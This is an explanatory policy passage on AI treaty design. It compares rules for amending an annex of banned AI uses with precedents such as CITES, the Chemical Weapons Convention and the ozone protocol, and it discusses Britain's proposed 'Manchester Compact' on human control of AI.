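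An AI treaty might have 100 parties and an annex of banned uses. If sixty parties want to add software that imitates a relative's voice to obtain money, ten object, and thirty take no interest, the rule for changing the annex determines how many states the new ban applies to.

| Rule for additions | Parties bound by the new entry | Treaty with a similar rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each party must ratify | at most 60 | annex to the terrorist financing convention |
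| A vote binds everyone who does not opt out | 90 | lists of protected species in the wildlife trade convention, CITES |
| A vote binds everyone | 100 | annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention |

In all three cases, nobody can use the occasion to reopen the rest of the treaty, including the definition of AI and the exemption for defence. The rules differ mainly in how they treat the thirty parties that do nothing. Many governments are slow to ratify amendments they don't object to, so a rule that treats silence as consent can save years.

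The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general ban with lists that its parties can update. It bans toxic chemicals except for permitted purposes such as medicine and industry, and the lists determine which chemicals countries must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018, attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent from the Novichok group, which was not on the lists. Using the poison was already illegal under the general ban. The parties added Novichok agents to the lists in November 2019, and the change took effect the following June. An AI treaty could likewise pair a general duty with a list of models or uses that inspectors check.

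States are more willing to give up their veto over technical lists than over new crimes. The ozone protocol similarly lets a two-thirds vote bind all parties to a faster phase-out of a chemical already on its list, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Governments would probably want at least as much control over an annex of AI crimes, since a new crime can send their citizens to prison and parliaments usually have to pass a law first. A compute threshold or a list of required tests would suit a binding vote better.

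### Britain's proposal for shared principles

Britain wants to begin with principles that may not be in a treaty at all. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, Andy Burnham proposes a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain would try to conclude while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Its core principle is that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Burnham calls for agreement on four "guardrails":

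- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement on AI regulation before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. The government's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

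The compact would resemble the opening stage of a framework convention and share its weakness, which is that broad principles don't decide specific cases. Nearly everyone can support quick reporting, but that principle doesn't settle whether OpenAI waited too long when it took four weeks or more to report the Medicare breach. A fixed deadline, such as New York's 72 hours, does. The standards could supply such numbers, and a government could then put them into law. Britain could also pass a narrow law on reporting incidents now and adjust it later, so waiting for the G20 would delay it needlessly.

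Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the United States and China. *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), also from Chatham House, describes international coordination as "close to impossible" at present, because both countries put national advantage first. It recommends that governments and companies prepare for a crisis caused by AI and plan how to use the aftermath to reach agreement.

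The terrorism treaties support this advice. States could sign the financing convention soon after the attacks of 11 September because its text was already complete. Even if the G20 agrees only on principles in 2027, Britain could use the talks to draft short treaties on matters such as incident reporting, so that governments have a text ready to sign if a serious accident changes their minds.
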